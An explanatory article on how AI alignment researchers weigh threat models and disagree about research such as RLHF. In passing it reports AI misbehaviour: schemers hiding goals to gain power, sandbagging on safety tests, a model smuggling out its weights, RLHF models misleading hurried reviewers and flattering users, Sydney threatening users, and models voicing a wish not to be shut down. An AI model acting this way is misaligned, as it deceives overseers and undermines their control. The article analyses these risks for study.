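# Why AI alignment researchers disagree about which research does good and which does harm

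## How the same effect can be judged good by one researcher and bad by another

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and above all how to prevent future systems that are more capable than their human supervisors from causing a catastrophe. The field took shape in the 2000s and 2010s as theoretical work on machines that did not yet exist. Today alignment researchers also run experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some train these models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Others try to interpret a model's internal computations, build tools to monitor its behavior, or write tests for dangerous abilities.

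One group of alignment researchers may consider a method essential to making the world safer while another considers it useless or even harmful. Often the two groups agree on the method's effect, meaning what it changes in AI systems or in the people who build them, and disagree only about whether that change is good.

### Effects, likelihoods and values

Suppose a new training method seems to make a language model's answers more accurate. Two researchers could disagree about whether the method does good in three ways. They might disagree about the effect, if one suspects that the answers have only become more convincing. They might agree on the effect but disagree about which catastrophes are likely, because one expects disaster from an AI too capable to control and the other expects it from people relying on wrong answers. Or they might agree on the effect and the likely catastrophes but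 disagree about how bad the outcomes would be, for instance whether a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as human extinction.

Disagreements about effects and likelihoods are factual. Evidence bears on both, but far more easily on effects, which a laboratory can often measure, than on the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened. Disagreements about how good or bad an outcome would be are about values, and people who know all the same facts can still have them. A rough test for any particular dispute is whether the two researchers would give the same verdict if they shared every factual belief. If they would, the dispute is factual, even if it is heated.

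### Threat models and pathways

A *threat model* is an account of how a catastrophe would come about, specific enough to show which interventions would prevent it. Alignment researchers took the term from computer security and define it differently. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines it as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or unending tyranny. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* that a threat model combines a development model, which explains how people come to build very powerful AI, with a risk model, which explains how that AI leads to disaster.

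Two researchers can share a risk model and still want different research. For example, both may fear a deceptive AI, but one may expect it to come from a larger version of today's language models and the other from a design nobody has invented yet. Only the first then has much reason to care about experiments on today's models.

A *pathway* is one route to catastrophe within a threat model. Five of them recur in arguments about alignment research.

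The most discussed risk is takeover by a *scheming* AI, one that behaves well in training and tests in order to gain power later. An AI with goals of its own would have a reason to hide them while people could still retrain it or switch it off.

*Slop* is AI output that looks right but is wrong, with no intent to deceive. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) discusses a scenario by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, in which a company builds *early transformative AI*, the first systems that can greatly speed up research but are still well short of superintelligence. The company asks the system how to align a superintelligence, receives a plausible but mistaken answer, and relies on it to build the superintelligence.

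Another pathway is misuse, in which a person instructs an AI to do harm. Misuse ranges from attacks by a hacker or terrorist to a small group using AI to seize power over a country. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, does not sharply separate misuse from AI takeover. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, and points out that outsiders may not know, or need to know, which members are in charge.

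In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence as AI gradually takes on economic, cultural and political roles, with no sudden takeover and no culprit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, has a broader category for such harms, "structural risks", which nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment.

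A *near miss* is an AI whose goals come close to human values but differ in a way that causes vast suffering. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, imagines people asking an AI to fill the universe with happy minds. The AI gets "happy" slightly wrong and creates minds with severe mental illness. He thinks an AI that cared only about making paperclips might cause much less suffering, because it would have less reason to create anything resembling a person.

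### Adding up the effects

When researchers agree on a technique's effects, their verdicts still depend on how likely they think each pathway is. A short formula makes the dependence exact:

change in risk = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability a researcher assigns to catastrophe by pathway *i*, dᵢ is the proportion by which the technique raises or lowers that probability, and Σ means adding up the products over all pathways. If the total is negative, risk falls and the technique has a *net benefit*.

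In an invented example, three alignment researchers, Anna, Ben and Carla, agree that a technique raises the takeover risk from a scheming AI by 10%, cuts the risk from slop by 20%, and raises the risk from misuse by 15%. They disagree only about how likely each of these dangers is, but that can lead them to very different verdicts on the technique.

| | Takeover | Slop | Misuse | All three | Change in risk |
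|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed effect of the technique | +10% | −20% | +15% | | |
| Anna's probabilities | 20% | 5% | 2% | 27% | +1.3 points |
| Ben's probabilities | 3% | 15% | 5% | 23% | −1.95 points |
| Carla's probabilities | 2% | 3% | 20% | 25% | +2.6 points |

For Anna, the technique adds 2 percentage points of takeover risk (0.20 × 0.10), removes 1 point of slop risk (0.05 × 0.20) and adds 0.3 points of misuse risk (0.02 × 0.15), for a net increase of 1.3 points. The same calculation gives a net decrease of 1.95 points for Ben and a net increase of 2.6 points for Carla.

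All three put the total risk of catastrophe at around a quarter. Asking them for this estimate, as people in the field often do, would therefore not reveal who supports the technique.

Anna and Carla both oppose the proposal, but for different reasons, and either of two changes would put them on opposite sides. If the developer restricts access so tightly that the technique no longer helps anyone misuse AI, Carla calculates a fall in risk of 0.4 points and becomes a supporter, while Anna still calculates a rise of 1 point. If the developer instead removes the effect on takeover, Anna calculates a fall of 0.7 points and becomes a supporter, while Carla's estimate hardly changes, at a rise of 2.4 points.

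The formula also identifies the *crux*, the disputed question whose answer would change someone's verdict. Ben supports the technique as long as he puts the risk from slop above 5.25%. Good evidence that human experts catch AI errors in time could lower his estimate below that. Anna would have to raise her estimate from 5% to more than 11.5% to agree with him. More experiments on what the technique does wouldn't change either verdict, because Ben and Anna already agree about that.

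Adding the terms in this way assumes that at most one of the pathways can happen, but more than one can. Shah and colleagues sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and warn that these categories can overlap and do not cover every risk. In one of their examples, a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. This case belongs in both Anna's column and Carla's.

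Overlap between the pathways makes little difference here. If the three were independent, so that two could happen by coincidence, the changes in risk would be +1.32, −1.88 and +2.55 points, almost the same as before. The formula has a bigger problem if one pathway makes another more likely. In the threat model Bales describes, AI causes several harms, such as disinformation, wider access to weapons and growing inequality, which interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. But if the model is right, a technique that slightly worsens disinformation could also raise the probability of quite different disasters, and nobody could fill in the table one column at a time. In that case the formula would still be good for finding out where two people disagree, but it would be of little use as a forecast.

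### Two real cases

In Ngo's example, a company releases a powerful AI model for anyone to download, and two people who worry about biological weapons judge the release differently. Someone who fears terrorists will oppose it because it gives terrorists a tool they would otherwise lack. But Ngo points out that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. States will have powerful AI whether or not companies release it, and an open model helps everyone else with defence, so someone who mainly fears states might want more open releases. Both people could describe their worry as "AI and bioweapons" and never notice that they have different threat models in mind.

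Demski argues that if slop is the main danger, safety researchers should consider work that makes AI reason more soundly, even though most of them would class it as capabilities research and avoid it. The usual worry is *acceleration*, meaning that safety research can bring more capable AI sooner by making systems more useful or attracting investment. A commenter on the post raises this worry, arguing that if the abilities that help with safety are also the dangerous ones, bringing them forward by a day gains no time.

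This disagreement is partly about effects, because it depends on whether anyone can improve the helpful abilities separately. It is also partly about how AI company executives would behave. Demski concedes that his view depends on early transformative AI doing much less harm by answering "I don't know" than by producing convincing slop. He agrees that if the leading companies are so confident that they would continue regardless of what their own AI told them, sharing almost any insight of this kind with them would be a mistake.

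### When outcomes differ in worth

The totals so far treat every catastrophe as equally bad. We can represent a disagreement about values by multiplying each term by a weight for how bad that outcome would be. Suppose Carla decides that a seizure of power by humans would be only a tenth as bad as the other two catastrophes. Her weighted total falls from +2.6 to −0.1, so she now narrowly favours the technique, even though her factual beliefs haven't changed.

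This matters most for near misses, such as an AI that holds a perfect description of human values with the sign reversed, so that it pursues the worst outcome instead of the best. Tomasik contrasts people who want to maximise something rare, such as happiness, with people who want to minimise something rare, such as suffering. Someone who cares only about happiness would find this outcome little worse than most other futures, since those also contain very little of the happiness that is possible. Someone who cares about suffering could find it enormously worse. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Then, if the chance of a reversed sign were above one in a million, it would be harmful, in expectation, that anyone had ever held values opposed to suffering. He calls the calculation simplistic and does not endorse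 its conclusion, but it shows how a pathway that most researchers would leave out of the table can outweigh everything in it.

Values can also change the probabilities. Classical utilitarians, who count both happiness and suffering, would probably want an AI to fill the universe with happy minds. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would never ask for this, so an AI that faithfully served them could not botch that request. But some people worry about vast suffering without holding unusual values. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) claims that such outcomes are comparable to extinction in both probability and severity, and that many different value systems have an interest in preventing them. The claim about probability is empirical, so someone who shared all of Sotala and Gloor's values could still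 reject it.

### Three ideals under one name

*Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is the fullest academic statement of the idea that threat models drive these disputes. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) observe that "alignment" is a relation, so anyone using the word needs to say what they are aligning and with what. They find three ideals in the research literature with different answers to these questions.

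| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what | Harms they fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that they can measure locally | The developer's intentions | None in particular |
| Social Judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | An outside moral or social standard | From competence or incompetence |
| Takeover Avoidance | What a future, very powerful AI optimises for | Goals that involve no takeover | From competence |

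Under the ideal of Task Reliability, an AI is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible, so a model that follows instructions better is better aligned. Under Social Judiciousness, an AI is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommendation system that wins as many clicks as its designers hoped but makes its users addicted or polarised succeeds by the first standard and fails by the second. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of alignment in this sense, because a system with such aims would have an incentive to behave well in tests.

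Jha and colleagues divide threat models by whether the harm comes from an AI being very good at something (*harms from misdirected competence*) or bad at something (*harms from incompetence*), as when police forces rely on predictions from a model that has learned shallow or biased associations. They argue (Proposition 3.1) that different threat models lead to trade-offs between alignment ideals, because interventions that make AI systems more competent reduce harms from incompetence but can increase harms from misdirected competence. A researcher devoted to one ideal may therefore have grounds to oppose what a researcher devoted to another recommends. The paper's leading example is work to stop models inventing facts.

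In terms of the formula, Proposition 3.1 means that some interventions have effects of opposite sign on different pathways. Google DeepMind's strategy paper supports this from a quite different starting point. Shah and colleagues list four ways to prevent AI mistakes, the first of which is to improve the AI's capabilities. But they also expect that the further an AI's abilities exceed people's, the harder it will be for people to supervise it. They can accept this tension because they think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes outside the scope of their strategy.

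Jha and colleagues give no measure of how large the opposing effects are. They leave open how much the methods that stop a model from inventing facts also improve the abilities it would need for scheming, and whether a model that better understands its own situation becomes better at *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on a safety test on purpose. If the increases are tiny, hardly anyone's verdict would depend on them. Jha and colleagues reply to critics who want numbers that researchers must get the concepts straight before they can measure anything. That is fair, but their proposition is still only a claim that trade-offs exist, and how common or large they are is unknown.

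The division into two kinds of harm is also too coarse to fully explain the disputes. Anna and Carla both fear competent AI but want different things done about it. Slop fits both kinds, since the model in Wentworth's scenario is good at sounding right and bad at being right. A researcher who fears slop needs to know whether a technique makes AI better at being right or only at sounding right, and the description "makes AI more competent" doesn't specify which.

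The paper also describes a source of conflict that has less to do with threat models. It is easier to check that a model performs a fixed task than to check that it avoids every possible way of going wrong. A developer can therefore make a model better at what it is meant to do while the model gets worse at avoiding unwanted behavior. Researchers who look at different measurements will then disagree about whether the model has become better or worse aligned. Sharing their data would resolve much of this disagreement.

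### Whether the disputes are only about values

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that disagreements about "alignment" are merely normative, or that one broad concept of alignment covers all three ideals. Against the second claim, they argue that no single ideal can unify two others if an intervention advances one and sets back the other. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", since nothing can be both at once.

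This does not follow. A drug can lower a patient's risk of stroke and raise the risk of bleeding, and a doctor can still pursue the single aim of keeping the patient alive. An AI that avoids takeover can also be reliable and socially harmless; the conflict comes from the means available to achieve this. The formula is a unifying ideal of the kind Jha and colleagues rule out, since anyone who wants to minimise total risk has reason to care about every column. But Anna, Ben and Carla share that aim, and two of them still oppose what the third supports, so agreeing on it would not end the disputes.

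They have a stronger answer to the claim that the disputes are purely normative, though they overstate it. They write that almost no one wants an AI takeover, so researchers who prefer another ideal must prefer it because they find a takeover implausible, and plausibility is a matter of fact. But a researcher could think takeover quite likely and still work on biased medical software, because she believes she owes more to people whom AI is harming now, or because she sees nothing useful she could do about takeover. The first reason is a value, and the second is a factual belief about what she can accomplish, not about how likely a takeover is.

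Even so, the researchers also disagree about the facts, so their dispute is not purely normative. Jha and colleagues quote prominent researchers who have called the concern about takeover "nonsense" or the alignment problem "ridiculously overblown", and these are judgements about what is likely to happen.

### Whether the ideals converge in practice

A more modest objection is that the ideals can conflict but rarely do. Jha and colleagues take this objection more seriously and give two examples that support it: filtering a model's training data, and having outside organisations evaluate the finished system.

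Under the formula, if a technique lowers the risk on some pathways and raises it on none, Anna, Ben and Carla will all support it, whatever probabilities they hold. They may still disagree about whether it is worth funding.

Data filtering meets this condition less clearly than it first appears to, because "filtering" covers several techniques. A researcher who fears biological weapons would remove technical papers on viruses. One who fears scheming might remove descriptions of how laboratories test their models, and one who fears discrimination would remove hateful text but try to keep the writing of the groups it targets. The other two researchers might consider each filter harmless, but that has to be shown for each one. It is also uncertain how much filtering would weaken useful abilities. Jha and colleagues expect the loss to be minimal. Shah and colleagues discuss the related attempt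 to remove dangerous abilities from a model altogether, and report that this has so far proved hard to achieve and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical.

The paper's doubts about outside evaluation are weak. It notes that evaluations vary widely, so officials might order a test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers when their real concern is demographic bias, or the reverse. That would waste money and attention. But testing a model for self-copying does not make it more biased, and a regulator with a larger budget could order both tests. The ideals here compete for resources, a milder conflict than the one in Proposition 3.1, where success by one standard is itself a setback by another. They would directly conflict only if a model's passing the wrong test reassured officials so much that they stopped looking for the danger that mattered.

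Jha and colleagues add that anyone who claims broad convergence needs to give a positive argument for it, and that they have found none in the published literature. Ngo's talk contains one for misuse and misalignment. A company that wants to catch malicious users must monitor conversations, and much of the same machinery will monitor the AI. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger someone has planted to change a model's behaviour, is technically similar to finding out whether a model would turn on its developers given the opportunity. Ngo also suggests that defences against people who trick a model into misbehaving resemble defences against another AI that passes the model hidden messages.

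All of those examples concern dangers from competent AI, and they make convergence credible for research on monitoring or restraining a capable system. They don't make it credible for a technique that makes the system more capable. Anna, who fears a scheming AI, and Ben, who fears a mistaken one, would still disagree about such a technique even if they agreed about every monitor and test.

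## The case for improving today's training methods, and the dispute over human feedback

Much of the argument about techniques that make AI more useful has centred on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI who worried about AI catastrophes adapted the method to language models, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Some alignment researchers consider it a necessary step towards controlling more powerful systems. Others think it sped up the development of those systems, or that it rewards models for fooling the people who judge them.

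Researchers can support such work without believing that today's methods will be enough. Someone who expects a simple method to fail can learn more from watching it fail than from arguing about how it might. Many proposals for supervising stronger AI also include the simple method. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. Researchers could not try this with language models until they had a practical way to train a model on human verdicts.

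### How models learn from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to help anyone. When someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

To make it helpful, developers usually begin by having people write good answers and training the model to imitate them, which is known as supervised fine-tuning. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

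P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty if the model becomes very different from its starting version. Without the penalty, it may learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike. Because the reward model stands in for the human reviewers at this stage, training needs relatively few human judgements. In an early demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

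Most of the arguments below date from 2022 and 2023, and training has changed since then. Developers now get many of the judgements from AI models that apply written principles. They also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported in January 2025 that it had trained its R1 model using automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Human preferences still matter most where no automatic check exists, as with tone or with advice that has no single right answer.

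### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, he published a defence of that work. He wrote that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in the deeper problems that such training might have. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start working on those problems.

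He had considered using feedback generated by a program to show that a model could learn from a practical number of judgements. His manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 and wanted to move on from RLHF to research on debate. He then started a larger team, which finished its first project with language models in 2019.

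Christiano argues that it is hard to interest other researchers in a possible flaw in RLHF before anyone has built an RLHF system or seen the flaw. He also thinks much of the earlier alignment research tackled problems that RLHF solves by itself, and was necessary only if learning from people required impractically many human judgements. Once researchers saw that it did not, they knew which problems were left. He also values the practice researchers get in making ideas work. By his account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, often dismisses plans as too complicated to work, including some that are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the reviewers. Christiano believes engineers can build such systems in small steps.

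He expects disagreement about RLHF to come down to some background beliefs he has held since 2015. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people, perhaps with AI help, judge its actions by their likely consequences, and to train it to take the actions they rate highly. The alternatives he has in mind include writing human values as a formula and formally defining *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to be corrected, retrained or shut down. He expects the simple approach to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because an AI could behave well until it could do irreversible damage. But he thinks it very unclear whether these problems become fatal to the approach before or after AI has transformed society, including alignment research. Many of the possible fixes would also still involve learning from expensive judgements.

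The benefits Christiano claims depend on these beliefs, which form part of a threat model. Practice with RLHF is valuable if the problems appear gradually, in systems too weak to do great harm, but much less so if the first serious failure comes from an AI that nobody can stop. Christiano agrees that if the whole approach could not work, this would be a powerful argument against RLHF research, mainly because most of its benefits would be unreal, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that. He says that nearly all the arguments for failure apply only above human ability, and that how far above is unclear. He considers it an open empirical question whether models would learn to hide their aims despite simple countermeasures. He thinks existing arguments make this plausible but cannot justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

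Christiano also admits that he underestimated, by a factor of about a hundred, how large models would have to be before debate and similar methods started giving interesting results. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on ideas that suited small models. He finds this the most convincing argument that his work didn't have much impact, though it gives no reason to think that the work did harm.

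### Whether RLHF brought dangerous AI closer

The acceleration objection, by contrast, is that RLHF does harm by speeding up AI capabilities. In a comment on Christiano's essay, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which they saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020. The bank UBS soon estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application, and the critic then raised the estimate of its impact by half.

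Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the public, whereas its earlier models were mainly for software developers. ChatGPT was also easy to use, and most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought people would have responded in much the same way to a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations.

Two OpenAI models gave some evidence on this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and for text-davinci-003 it added reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. But such comparisons mostly measure ordinary performance, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the worst things users can get it to say.

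The critic found support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained Sydney without RLHF, and the critic considered the result commercially unviable. This is weak evidence, because an outside observer was guessing at how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Sydney also repeated itself in a way that earlier models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

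They also disagreed about what would have happened if alignment researchers had not worked on RLHF. Christiano was sure that someone would have developed it eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and might not have worked on it if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. The only other company with a comparable programme was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, so its work wasn't evidence of what an unconnected company would have done. The critic also remembered defenders of RLHF research claiming that the work might not happen without them.

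This counterfactual helps either side less than it may seem. Whether alignment researchers brought RLHF forward by a month or a year, they brought forward both its commercial effects and the study of its failures, so if the speedup was small, both the harm and the benefit were small. Another commenter concluded that the work must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

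When Christiano and the critic compared figures, they found that part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. The critic was counting all investment in AI, at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. They still disagreed about how much sooner the increase would bring powerful AI.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
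|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| The critic | The investment and racing that followed ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The critic's figure is higher partly because the critic thought the new money was more likely than most AI investment to go directly towards human-level AI, and guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. The figure also allows for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than the average suggests. Apart from timing, the critic worried that regulation would be much harder with both Google and Microsoft in the race.

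All of these figures are guesses, and how much harm the lost weeks did depends on what people would have done with them. As an invented example, suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Then Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT implies an increase in risk of 0.04 to 0.15 points, and the critic's implies 0.3 to 0.6 points. RLHF research would still have reduced risk overall if what researchers learned from it lowered the risk by more than that. They don't estimate that reduction in their argument about history.

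Christiano also doubts that a delay gained by avoiding RLHF would last. He argues that if companies had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would have risen more abruptly once they realized what it could do. He would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous. One reader objected that people might take the discovery of AI's abilities as a reason not to rush ahead, in which case the delay would be a real gain. Better information about ChatGPT would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how companies and governments behave.

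Later developments make one of Christiano's claims look weaker. He wrote that RLHF does not seem to increase the abilities most relevant to risk, and has only an indirect effect by making AI more useful. Since 2024, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has become a major way of making language models better at mathematics and programming. Christiano mentions that the early RLHF projects at OpenAI had to build significant infrastructure for working with language models. Some of that experience may have helped with the later training, a form of acceleration largely missing from the 2023 argument about investment. How much it helped is uncertain, like the rest of the counterfactual, because other researchers already knew a great deal about reinforcement learning.

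### Whether human feedback teaches models to deceive

A different objection to RLHF would hold even if it had not sped up the arrival of powerful AI. John Wentworth, whose scenario about slop appeared in the previous section, argues that human feedback rewards deceiving the reviewer. A model earns reward when its answer looks good to people, so training favours answers that look good over answers that are good whenever the two differ.

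Random mistakes by reviewers would do limited harm, since they tend to cancel out over many judgements. Yudkowsky expects more harm because people make regular, predictable errors. A model that learns to predict human approval accurately will learn those errors too, and can then exploit them.

Sam Marks, who was then new to alignment research, considered the objection valid but not decisive. He argued that if the reward model is very accurate, deception may not be the easiest way for a model to earn reward, and that only experiments can show whether it is. Researchers might also combine RLHF with other methods, such as examining a model's internal computations, to discourage or catch deception.

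Marks suggested using AI to help evaluate what people cannot judge themselves, such as whether a proposed economic policy is good. Researchers would divide the evaluation into easier questions and train models to help answer them. In a related project, OpenAI had models summarise short passages of a book and then summarise the summaries, so that people never had to judge a whole book at once. Marks thought the results were merely okay.

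Marks also anticipated the reply that a superintelligence would always find a way to earn more reward by manipulating people than by doing what they want, and that no penalty would stop it. The dispute therefore depends on how well reviewers can tell good answers from convincing bad ones, which kind a model learns to produce when both earn reward, and whether the result changes once the model is more capable than its reviewers.

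In a related discussion about whether people could safely use AI to write alignment plans, one participant put the first of these questions in mathematical form. Suppose that, of all possible 10,000-bit documents, 2²⁰⁰ look to a human reviewer like promising plans for aligning AI, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A promising-looking plan picked at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working. Longer reviews would reduce the number of plans that look promising. The participant guessed that this number might be 2²⁵⁰ after a top researcher had thought for a day and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years, which would still leave far more bad plans than good ones.

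The numbers are made up. If the argument is meant to show that nobody can trust a plan that looks good, it proves too much, because the same count applies to plans that people write, and some of those are good. People are mostly trying to find the truth rather than picking at random from everything persuasive, which leads them to a small set of plans, a larger share of which are sound. So the count shows that human approval alone can't guarantee a good plan, and that a lot depends on what the AI is trying to do when it writes one. That depends in turn on what training teaches it, which Marks wanted to settle by experiment.

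Researchers have now run some of those experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

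OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the reward that limited flattery.

This evidence supports Wentworth's claim about the effect, at least when reviewers are hurried or easily pleased. It doesn't show that the models had hidden aims, because a model can learn to write convincing wrong answers without representing them as wrong, which would make the result slop. It also doesn't show that the problem is impossible to fix, since OpenAI noticed the flattery and removed it. Critics answer that removing the faults people notice may leave the others in place. This argument has led to a separate dispute over legible and illegible problems.

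Some critics prefer models that only imitate human text, because they think reinforcement learning makes models more likely to act on goals of their own. They cite an Anthropic study in which RLHF models expressed a wish not to be shut down. But another commenter notes that the study found much the same in large models without RLHF. Christiano suspects that equally useful models of each kind differ little in safety, and that only experiments could establish the difference. He adds that if RLHF does carry special risks, people are far more likely to avoid them by understanding the method than by hoping nobody thinks of it.

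### Nielsen's claim about practical alignment work

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen extended the acceleration objection from RLHF to practical alignment work in general, which he called "extremely accelerationist". He thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users quickly got to post racist messages. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so these controls are part of what makes a nuclear arsenal possible. He argues that alignment similarly makes AI attractive to customers and investors and acceptable to governments.

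Nielsen admires the honesty of Christiano's essay but thinks Christiano only partly confronts how much his own work will hasten dangerous systems. Nielsen describes a dilemma without concluding that researchers should stop. Practical work may be the only way to learn to build safe AI, but it may also speed up a disaster while hardly improving the odds of avoiding it.

The comparison with bombs is persuasive only if companies would have had no other way to make chatbots presentable. Christiano believes they would have found cruder methods that solved most of the same commercial problems. To that extent, Nielsen's claim depends, like the $10 billion estimate, on an uncertain judgment about what would have happened otherwise. The claim also fits some alignment work much better than the rest. A method that makes a chatbot polite and helpful improves the product, whereas a test that reveals a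 dangerous ability may delay its release.

In a later talk, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives the claim a different basis. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, which he defines as AI that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task and can act in the physical world. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power such systems will give their users, whether or not any AI escapes human control. The systems might help someone discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity.

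Nielsen argues that a system that refuses dangerous requests offers little protection against this, because other people will build systems that don't refuse. Armed forces are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds dangerous knowledge, and some open-source developers will object to the restrictions on principle. Removing safeguards from a published model is also cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

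This version depends much more on a threat model than on history. Carla, who feared misuse far more than takeover in the previous section's example, could accept it even if RLHF worked perfectly. Anna, who mainly fears a scheming AI, would tolerate a great deal of acceleration to get a method that reliably prevented scheming.

The reply Nielsen takes most seriously is that people will deal with dangerous technologies as they arise, as they usually have. They could control the equipment for making viruses, for instance, and use AI to help. He expects this to work in the short term, but doubts that institutions could keep up over a longer period if AI made discoveries in quick succession. Some simple weapons may also have no good defence. One reader disagreed, arguing that ordinary defences can only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence might protect the world better than any human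 institution could. That would be a reason to put alignment first. Another factual question they disagree about is whether the first superintelligence would have that much of an advantage over everyone else's.

### When safety research becomes product research

Nielsen also objects to treating "capabilities" and "alignment" as separate kinds of work, since most practical alignment research is both. He thinks this separation has led to bad funding decisions. If a funder pays for alignment research that mainly produces a better product, the funder has paid for work that a company would otherwise do itself.

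Others raised the same worry about RLHF before ChatGPT came out. One sceptic argued that AI companies would train their models on human feedback anyway, because badly behaved products would embarrass them. The sceptic thought safety researchers should therefore leave this to the companies and work on the problems that human feedback won't solve. Defenders answered that RLHF will go wrong in ways that force companies to look for help, and that it would be good for safety researchers to have published a body of work on those failures by then. The sceptic found this reasonable but wondered whether the benefit was large enough to justify the effort.

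The sceptic also worried that failures in weak models might teach little about strong ones. If one of today's chatbots misleads customers about a product, training can probably make it more honest. But a model that plans ahead and can detect that people are watching might respond to the same training by concealing its intentions better. On this view, researchers could fix many visible faults and improve many products, yet learn little about the failure that matters most. Christiano expects the weaker systems to be informative. He wants researchers to create small-scale cases in which a model behaves well until it can overpower its overseer, so that they can study the problem before it is dangerous.

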